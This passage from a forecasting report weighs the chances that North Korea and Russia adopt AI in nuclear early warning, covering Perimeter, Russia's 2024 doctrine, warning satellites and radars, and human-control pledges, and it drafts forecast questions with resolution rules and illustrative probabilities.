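The illustrative estimate is about 32%. It combines a 45% chance that the upgrade is in daily use by then, an 80% chance that the AI functions arrive with it instead of in a later version, and a 90% chance that an official source confirms both in time. The 45% is well above the 20% base rate for American warning satellites because this is new software for a network that has run since 2015, and because Seoul wants it for the transfer of command. The 45% could easily be too high, because Washington cut short the main combined exercise in August 2026, and ISW thinks the reduction could delay the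 transfer, which would make the upgrade less urgent. A companion question could ask whether the AI processes missile-warning data. A reasonable estimate for that is about 10%, mostly because officials may never disclose it.

The third question is about a pledge of human control. North Korea, which voted against resolution 80/23, has no such pledge on record.

> **Will North Korea promise by the end of 2028 that people will decide on any use of its nuclear weapons?**
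>
> This resolves Yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2028, the North Korean government, alone or with another government, publishes a statement that commits it to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons or rules out leaving that decision to AI or another automated system. Otherwise it resolves No. A statement that gives the authority to Kim Jong Un or to a named organisation does not count unless it also mentions human control, AI or automation. Votes on UN resolutions do not count. A joint statement counts only if a North Korean government or state-media outlet publishes the relevant sentence. If there is a Korean text, it prevails. Two readers of Korean who have no forecast on the question decide how it resolves, and a third decides if they disagree.

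Without the second sentence, a lenient adjudicator could decide that Article 89 already keeps a human in charge, because it gives Kim command of the nuclear forces. The rule on joint statements covers cases where an American readout reports a promise that North Korea never publishes.

The illustrative estimate is 4%. A summit that produces a published joint text might have a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with an 8% chance that the text includes such a sentence. Together these contribute about 2 percentage points, and the chance that North Korea makes the promise by itself adds 2 more. The promise would demand little of the North and suit a government that calls itself a responsible nuclear power. But it would weaken the threat of automatic retaliation, which is more effective while outsiders don't know what "automatic" means.

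The diplomacy is not encouraging either. ISW judged in August that the North was very unlikely to accept any arms control agreement, although Donald Trump said that month that he expected to meet Kim in 2026. Zwirko (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* that Kim inspected warhead designs in late November and rejected the idea of seeking "recognition" from other countries. A leader who doesn't want recognition has less reason to make reassuring pledges to get it. Outsiders may not ask for a pledge of human control, since 38 North's list of standards that Seoul should press on Pyongyang, from no first use to a ban on nuclear tests, doesn't include one. Vu, however, wants any future agreement to keep AI from having sole authority to launch.

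### Dates to watch

| When | What to look for | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| December each year | The South Korean defence ministry's work report (the 2025 report came out on 18 December) | Whether the command system keeps its 2029 date, and whether missile warning appears among its uses |
| Around 1 January each year | State media's report of the party's year-end meeting | A goal for AI in air defence or the Strategic Force would deserve a ratio of about 1.5 for the North |
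| August each year | The main US–South Korean exercise | Use of the upgraded system in an exercise would put it at the test stage |
| During 2027 | The South Korean firm LIG Nex1's target year for a command product that analyses reconnaissance data with AI | A delay would be a reason to lower the estimate for the combined system |
| 10 October each year | Parades or weapons displays for the party's anniversary | New radars or a second early-warning aircraft would give learned software more to work on |
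| 29 May 2028 | The end of the current National Assembly's term | A defence AI bill that has not passed by then lapses |
| During 2028 | The target for the transfer of wartime command, and for an "AI staff officer" model | A missed transfer would lower the estimate for 2029 |

A missed date in South Korea is evidence against adoption, since officials would normally announce success. A year without announcements from North Korea is very weak evidence, as is a lack of tender notices in China. New North Korean sensors would be stronger evidence than new slogans. A working fleet of early-warning aircraft or a modern long-range radar would remove the North's biggest obstacle to adoption and might justify doubling the estimate, even if state media never mentioned AI. Commercial satellites could photograph either one.

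## Russia

Unlike North Korea, Russia has warning satellites, a ring of large radars and command centres that combine their data. Outsiders can follow most of the hardware through public orbital data and commercial imagery, but they can see almost nothing of the software. Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for retaliating after the leadership is dead. Perimeter attracts far more attention than the warning network but is much less useful for forecasting AI adoption.

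### The warning system in late 2026

Russia's warning satellites belong to a system called EKS, or Kupol, which is meant to have ten. Russia launched the first in November 2015, nine months after losing the last of its older ones, and the sixth in November 2022. The *Blog archive* of Russian strategic nuclear forces, the nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig's website, mentions no launch since.

Analysts disagree about how many of Russia's early-warning satellites still work. In December 2025, public orbital data suggested that perhaps only one did, because others had stopped making the small corrections that keep a satellite on its path. Within days, satellite trackers noted that four satellites had roughly kept their positions and had begun drifting west together around September, which looked like a planned move. The reference page *Early warning* now says that four may be operational. Four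 could watch every likely launch area continuously, though reliable detection would probably take the full constellation of ten. With only one, Russia would depend on its radars for most of the day and lose the minutes of warning that satellites give before a missile climbs above the radars' horizon.

The newer satellites may also make machine-learning software more useful. The older ones watched from an angle at which the setting sun could easily blind them (Hendrickx, *EKS*), which caused the 1983 false alarm. Analysts believe the new ones can look straight down. They would then have to distinguish a rocket's heat from bright clouds and warm ground, and a filter trained on recorded launches might work better for this than a fixed threshold.

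*Early warning* lists 15 ground-based radars at 11 sites as operational, and 11 of the radars are modern Voronezh types. The list probably overstates the network's condition. Ukrainian drones hit the Armavir site in southern Russia on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. The page still lists them as operational, though nobody outside Russia seems to know whether they are working again. On 26 May there were reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk, with no clear sign of damage.

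New radars are also late. The archive reported construction at Olenegorsk in the far north in 2016, and that radar is still listed as unfinished, although the newest image on Google Earth dates from 2021. A radar planned for Zeya in the Far East in 2015 is missing from the 2026 list, and one considered for Crimea in 2017 is marked "planned (?)". None of the three is in service, so the rule of succession gives the next such project a 1 in 5 chance of entering service, the same rough figure as for American warning satellites.

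The satellites send their data to centres at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, and near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East. The centres process the data and pass it to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk. Machine-learning software could remove noise at the two satellite centres, classify tracks at the radars, or combine data from different sources and assess attacks at Solnechnogorsk.

The Don-2N radar of Moscow's missile defence system also contributes to early warning, so it is another place where Russia could adopt AI. *Early warning* reports that the radar and its command centre are undergoing a software upgrade, but doesn't specify the kind of software. As with the American ground system, the upgrade is more likely to involve better conventional code than AI, so it warrants a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 (illustrative, like all the ratios and probabilities for Russia below).

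The war gives Russia reasons both for and against adopting AI. Gaps in its network give it more reason to extract information from the remaining sensors, and its radars have had many real missiles and drones to record. But repairing a damaged radar takes priority over improving its software, and engineers who could train a classifier are in demand for weapons that Russia uses every day.

### How Perimeter works

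In September 2026 three news organisations reported a large upgrade to Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals called Kosvinsky Kamen. Many outlets presented this as the return of the "Dead Hand", the Western nickname for Perimeter. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, calls that reading wrong, because Russia never switched the system off. His account of the procedure goes like this:

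1. The warning system reports an attack, and the national leadership can issue a *preliminary command*. It launches nothing, but it makes it possible to transmit a launch order later.
2. The command centres wait for that order from the central command post.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Russian territory, they can issue the order themselves.
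4. The order goes out by many routes. Perimeter proper is one of them, a set of missiles that fly over the country broadcasting it. Silo missiles that survived the attack then launch without their crews doing anything.

The controversy is about whether a person has to act in step 3. In a 1985 memo, a Soviet official complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had received too little attention, so the Soviet Union evidently was not operating the system that way. Even that proposal would have activated the automatic mode only in a crisis. Victor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the bunker's upgrade after 2005, has written that it can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". The two words are easy to confuse in Russian, as in English, but an automated system helps people do a job, while an automatic one does it without them.

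Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, takes Khalin's remark to mean that modernisation has made the last human decision unnecessary once someone activates the system in the right mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin and founded the Dossier Center, which took part in the investigation. Podvig replies that the automatic option already existed in the 1980s. His account is better supported, which matters for forecasting because a capability that dates from the 1980s is not evidence that Russia has recently decided to automate launches.

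| Claim about Perimeter | Support | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Russia has recently upgraded the bunker | Thousands of purchase orders | Documented |
| Russia had shut it down and has revived it | Headlines; a chronology on a poster from the unit shows work continuing since 1982 | Wrong |
| Reserve centres can order a launch if the leaders are dead | Soviet-era evidence and Podvig's reconstruction | Well supported |
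| It can run with no person at the last step | Khalin's remark and the 1985 proposal | Plausible as a capability; nobody outside knows if it is ever in use |
| It is always on and could fire in peacetime | Popular accounts | Legend; the preliminary command has to come first |
| It runs on AI | Nothing in the documented procedure needs it | Legend |

The last row follows from the procedure. Conventional automation can check its short list of conditions: "Contact lost, explosions detected, preliminary command received". Khalin's remark should therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for machine learning, as should North Korea's use of the word "automatically".

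Podvig's point about where automation matters is more useful for forecasting. He thinks it hardly matters whether an officer in a reserve bunker turns a key on seeing a red light or the light's signal turns it, and he worries more about automating the earlier stage, when people assess the warning data and decide on the preliminary command. People can still catch a mistake at that stage, and have done so. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer, described how the Rocket Forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

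That argument seems right about where learned software would do the most harm, but it understates the risk at the bunker. A person or a machine must still confirm that the explosions are real, and telling a nuclear blast from an earthquake is an obvious use for machine learning. Software that does this would not count as early warning under the definition of adoption used so far, because it confirms an attack to a reserve post instead of reporting one to national leaders, so it deserves a separate question.

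Perimeter also makes speed less important. Podvig writes that Soviet forces planned from the early 1970s to ride out an attack and then retaliate, and that Russia by all indications still takes this approach. A president who trusts the reserve centres can issue the preliminary command and wait for proof, much as the leader of a state with survivable submarines can wait. Better assessment is still valuable because a false preliminary command removes one safeguard, but saving three minutes matters less.

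### The 2024 doctrine

On 19 November 2024 Putin approved a revised statement of nuclear policy, which lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Two of them concern information about an attack still in progress. The first, already in the 2020 version, is reliable information that ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies have been launched. The second, which is largely new, is reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic weapons or other craft have taken off in large numbers and crossed Russia's border.

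Su and colleagues observe that nuclear-armed states have begun to write the threat from advanced conventional weapons into their doctrines, and Russia's doctrine is a clear case. Neither condition requires an explosion, or even a nuclear warhead. A judgement about data triggers either one, so the quality and speed of that judgement matter more than they would in a doctrine that waited for a detonation.

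The new condition also makes the judgement harder. Ballistic missiles are fairly easy for a warning radar to identify because few other things move like them. Distinguishing a mass attack on Russia's nuclear forces from a large raid on oil refineries requires sorting hundreds of slow, low-flying objects of different kinds and predicting where they are going. Militaries want machine learning for this sort of problem. Most of the data would come from air-defence radars, which are part of the warning system only if their output reaches national leaders as warning. Russia could therefore add machine learning to air defence for ordinary reasons and end up using it in a nuclear decision without having planned to.

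There are reasons not to read too much into this. The conditions permit nuclear use but don't require it. On the day the doctrine was published, Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region, which on a literal reading met the first condition. Ukrainian drones have since crossed the border in large numbers many times, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. The word "reliable" also favors caution over speed. A government that takes it seriously would want a second sensor and an officer who can explain the result, and an opaque classifier provides neither. Russia has not published a definition of "reliable", so outsiders can't tell whether speed or caution matters more.

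A likelihood ratio of 1.2 seems fair for the doctrine. The doctrine shows that Moscow thinks more about air and missile attacks that are hard to classify, but a state with no interest in AI could have written the same text because of Ukraine's drone raids.

### What officials say about AI

Russian officials talk about AI in the armed forces so often that a search will always find some remarks, but most of them concern functions other than early warning.

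The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, have publicised their use of AI to guard launch sites, with automated security systems and patrol robots at missile bases. Any search for "AI" and "Rocket Forces" will return reports of these systems, but they look for intruders on the ground and do not help detect a missile attack. The reports are therefore almost no evidence about whether Russia will adopt AI in early warning (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

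In December 2024, Russia sent the United Nations a comment on weapons and military equipment with AI technologies. The comment discusses weapons in general and doesn't single out nuclear forces.

**Retaliation** is what Khalin was describing. He is retired, and he wrote about automation without needing to mention AI.

**Nuclear decisions** come up in Russia's 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference, in a sentence about human judgement.

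None of these statements describes machine-learning software in a warning radar, at Serpukhov-15 or at Solnechnogorsk. This is only weak evidence against adoption, because Russia has little reason to announce it, and a commander who boasts of robot guards may be choosing the one use of AI that is safe to discuss. If 80% of states that adopt and 90% of those that don't would produce a record like this one, the likelihood ratio is 0.89, which would lower a 13% estimate to about 12%.

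### Two texts on human control

The Arms Control Association reproduces both Russian texts in unofficial machine translations. In the December 2024 comment, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and treats the human decision-maker as responsible for any use of force. It opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. In the 2026 report, Russia says that people's involvement and judgement always have a "decisive role" in matters of nuclear weapons, including strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders.

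A 2021 Metaculus question asked whether Russia would clearly and publicly affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use. More than two years before the report, the question closed with forecasters at 1% and resolved No. It is unclear whether the sentence in the report would have changed the answer had it appeared in time.

The first argument for Yes is consistency, since Metaculus accepted the American promise to keep a human "in the loop". The Russian phrase "decisive role" is, if anything, stronger, because a machine can't overrule a person whose judgement is decisive. The Russian sentence is also public, official and explicitly about nuclear weapons, and it describes current practice rather than an aspiration.

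The case for No rests on the word "clearly". The sentence does not mention a decision to use nuclear weapons or its authorisation, and "in the field of nuclear weapons" could refer to maintenance, storage or planning. Perimeter in automatic mode would arguably comply, because the leaders would have issued the preliminary command and their judgement would have been decisive, even though a machine would have done the rest. The question was meant to cover exactly this arrangement. The vagueness is probably deliberate, since the Russian government objects to undefined terms when other countries propose them.

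The question's wording favors No. But an adjudicator who had already accepted the American sentence would find No hard to justify, so a forecaster should have given Yes a probability of perhaps 40%. Most of the uncertainty would have been about how Metaculus would resolve the question, with very little about Russia.

Russia's promise is the broadest and vaguest of those made by the nuclear powers. Read literally, it might cover early warning, but as diplomats usually mean such statements, it commits Russia to nothing that would affect a warning centre. It therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the forecast for early warning.

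Russia voted against resolution 80/23. According to RSIS, it said the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first. This objection is partly about who gets a say, and it is consistent with Russia's own UN draft on governing AI, which left out military uses. It is also convenient for Russia, because the talks among nuclear-armed states were not taking place. The vote suggests that Russia is much more likely to make a promise on AI and nuclear weapons at a leaders' meeting than at the UN.

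### How far to trust the sources

The best recent evidence about Russian nuclear command comes from procurement documents. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million of them, which the Danish outlet copied from a public database during 2024 while the authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. They include thousands of orders for Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024, covering more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

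This case should raise estimates of what can leak out of Russia, but only a little for software. A military that buys that much steel has to deal with many ordinary suppliers, one of which will use the public system, whereas a state design bureau can train a classifier without ordering anything. The orders began in 2018 and the story came out in September 2026, so a forecasting question that allowed two years for disclosure would have missed it. Access may also be harder now that the investigation has shown what the database contained.

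The day after Danwatch published its report, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta ran *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (2026). The headline states as fact that Russia has modernised Perimeter, but the article attributes the finding to the British and Danish journalists. An adjudicator who read only the headline might mistake it for official Russian confirmation of the Western report. A day later, the state broadcaster's news site published *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"* (2026), in which the military commentator Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok says that Perimeter will launch Russia's nuclear forces if the enemy has struck and contact with the leadership is lost. His quoted remarks omit the preliminary command, and a Russian state outlet has a strong incentive to make the system sound unstoppable.

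**Leaks and investigations.** The Sunday Times, Danwatch and the Dossier Center worked together, so they count as one source under a rule that requires two news organisations with separate evidence. But their accounts differ in quality. Podvig, whom the Dossier Center quotes, considers the Dossier Center's account the most detailed and notes that it avoids the claim of "reactivation".

On 3 December 2026 Russia launched a Soyuz rocket from Plesetsk, and Sputnik's *Russia Launches Soyuz-2.1b Rocket With Military Spacecraft* (2026) describes the cargo only as military satellites. After a November launch, Zak remarked on "increasing secrecy around space activities in the country" in *Russia to launch a dual-use satellite cluster*. Other countries and amateurs track what goes up, and the orbit narrows down the purpose, so this secrecy works poorly. However, satellite catalogues can't show whether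 a sensor works, so the same data has supported estimates of both one and four working satellites.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, required both sides to exchange data on missiles and warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Independent estimates such as *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) now lack this data. The loss is serious for warhead counts but matters much less for forecasting AI adoption in early warning, because the exchanges never covered warning radars or their software.

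### Three questions

The question to forecast is whether Russian warning crews will be using learned software by the end of 2029. A reasonable starting probability is 10%, between the 20% used for the United States and the 5% used for North Korea, because Russia has published no contract like the American ones but has far better sensors than North Korea. The doctrine (a factor of 1.2) and the software upgrade at the Moscow missile defence system (a factor of 1.1) raise the forecast to about 13%.

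A direct question would be a poor way to test that. If such use had a 5% chance of becoming public in time and there were a 1% chance of a false report, the right forecast would be 1.5%, and more than half of Yes resolutions would be wrong. The three questions below are about things outsiders can see.

> **Will Russia launch a missile-warning satellite by the end of 2028?**
>
> This resolves Yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2028, Russia launches a satellite that reaches orbit and whose main purpose is to detect missile launches. The satellite need not work. Either the Russian defence ministry must identify it as a warning satellite, or two specialists working independently must do so in print, using its orbit or other evidence. The orbit alone is not enough, because some communications satellites fly on similar paths. Identifications count only if published by 30 June 2029,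 and without a qualifying one the question resolves No. If specialists disagree, the majority of those who have published a view prevails, and a tie resolves No. Two people with no forecast on the question decide and publish their reasons, and a third decides if they disagree.

The base rate depends heavily on the period counted. Russia launched early-warning satellites in 6 of the 12 calendar years from 2015 to 2026, which by the rule of succession gives a 73% chance of at least one launch in the next two years. Counting only the four years since the last known launch gives 29%. The programme has clearly slowed, but its ageing satellites increasingly need replacing, so an illustrative estimate is 45%. Forecasters should first check the catalogue entry for the launch of 3 December 2026. If that was a warning satellite, the programme has restarted and the estimate should be nearer 65%.

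A Yes would provide little direct evidence about AI. It might still raise the probability from 13% to 15%, because new satellites bring new ground software, which gives engineers a chance to add AI.

> **Will a Russian official say by the end of 2028 that AI is in use or on test in missile warning?**
>
> The question resolves Yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2028, the Russian president, the defence ministry, its newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* or a serving officer or official speaking on the record under their own name states that AI, machine learning or a neural network processes data in Russia's missile-warning radars, satellites or command centres, whether in service or in tests. Statements in state media count only if they quote such a person. Plans do not count, and neither do remarks by retired officers or commentators, reports that rely on foreign journalists, or statements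 about guarding bases, guiding weapons or air defence that do not mention missile warning. The claim need not be true. The Russian text prevails over any translation. Two readers of Russian with no forecast on the question decide from archived copies, and a third breaks a tie. If nobody has found a qualifying statement by 31 January 2029, the answer is No.

There might be a 25% chance of a statement like this if crews will be using such software, and an 8% chance if they won't, since an official may describe a test or simply boast. This puts the forecast at about 10%. A Yes would raise the estimate of adoption from 13% to 32%, and a No would lower it to 11%. The main reason to expect a Yes at all is that Russian officials like to advertise new radars. The question excludes foreign journalism because of the Rossiyskaya Gazeta headline.

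> **Will Russia state by the end of 2028 that only people can decide to use nuclear weapons?**
>
> This resolves Yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2028, the Russian government, alone or with others, publishes a statement that people will make or control any decision to use its nuclear weapons, or that AI or another automated system will not make it. Otherwise it resolves No. Repeating the 2026 sentence about a "decisive role" does not count. A statement that the president takes the decision does not count unless it also mentions human control, AI or automation. UN votes do not count. A joint statement counts only if a Russian government website publishes the relevant sentence. The Russian text prevails over any translation. Two readers of Russian who have made no forecast on the question decide how it resolves, and a third breaks a tie.

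This question closes the gaps in the 2021 version. The "decisive role" exclusion settles the dispute described above in advance. The clause about the president is needed because Russia's doctrine already gives the president the decision but does not rule out a machine that acts after the president is dead. A joint text on nuclear matters with Washington or Beijing might have a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance of including such a sentence, which was short and undemanding enough for Xi Jinping to accept in 2024. That contributes 9 percentage points, and a statement by Russia alone might add 6, for a total of about 15%. Russia would lose little by making a statement, but a clear promise would make Perimeter somewhat less threatening.

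### Indicators to watch

Russian officers give interviews around Space Forces Day on 4 October, when the warning system gets some attention, and the Strategic Rocket Forces' anniversary on 17 December, so both dates are useful to forecasters. If a serving officer moved from discussing AI in robot guards to discussing it for radar data, that would warrant a likelihood ratio of about 3, in line with the second question.

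Orbital data on Russia's warning satellites are worth checking every few months. If the satellites make regular orbit corrections through 2027, the optimistic count of four was probably right. If the corrections stop, Russia will rely more on its radars, and in a crisis it will have less time and one fewer kind of sensor. That would make better radar software more attractive, but the bigger effect would be to raise the risk of a false alarm, whatever software Russia uses.

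New commercial satellite images of Armavir and Olenegorsk would show whether Russia can repair and finish radars during the war. Repairs at Armavir might be the most likely occasion for new software, since engineers replacing damaged electronics can change the processing at the same time, but the images would not show what they installed.

Finally, a procurement document that names Solnechnogorsk or Serpukhov-15 together with neural networks would outweigh everything else in this list. The database Danwatch copied may already contain one, since a few reporters could not read two million documents closely and were searching for information about a bunker.
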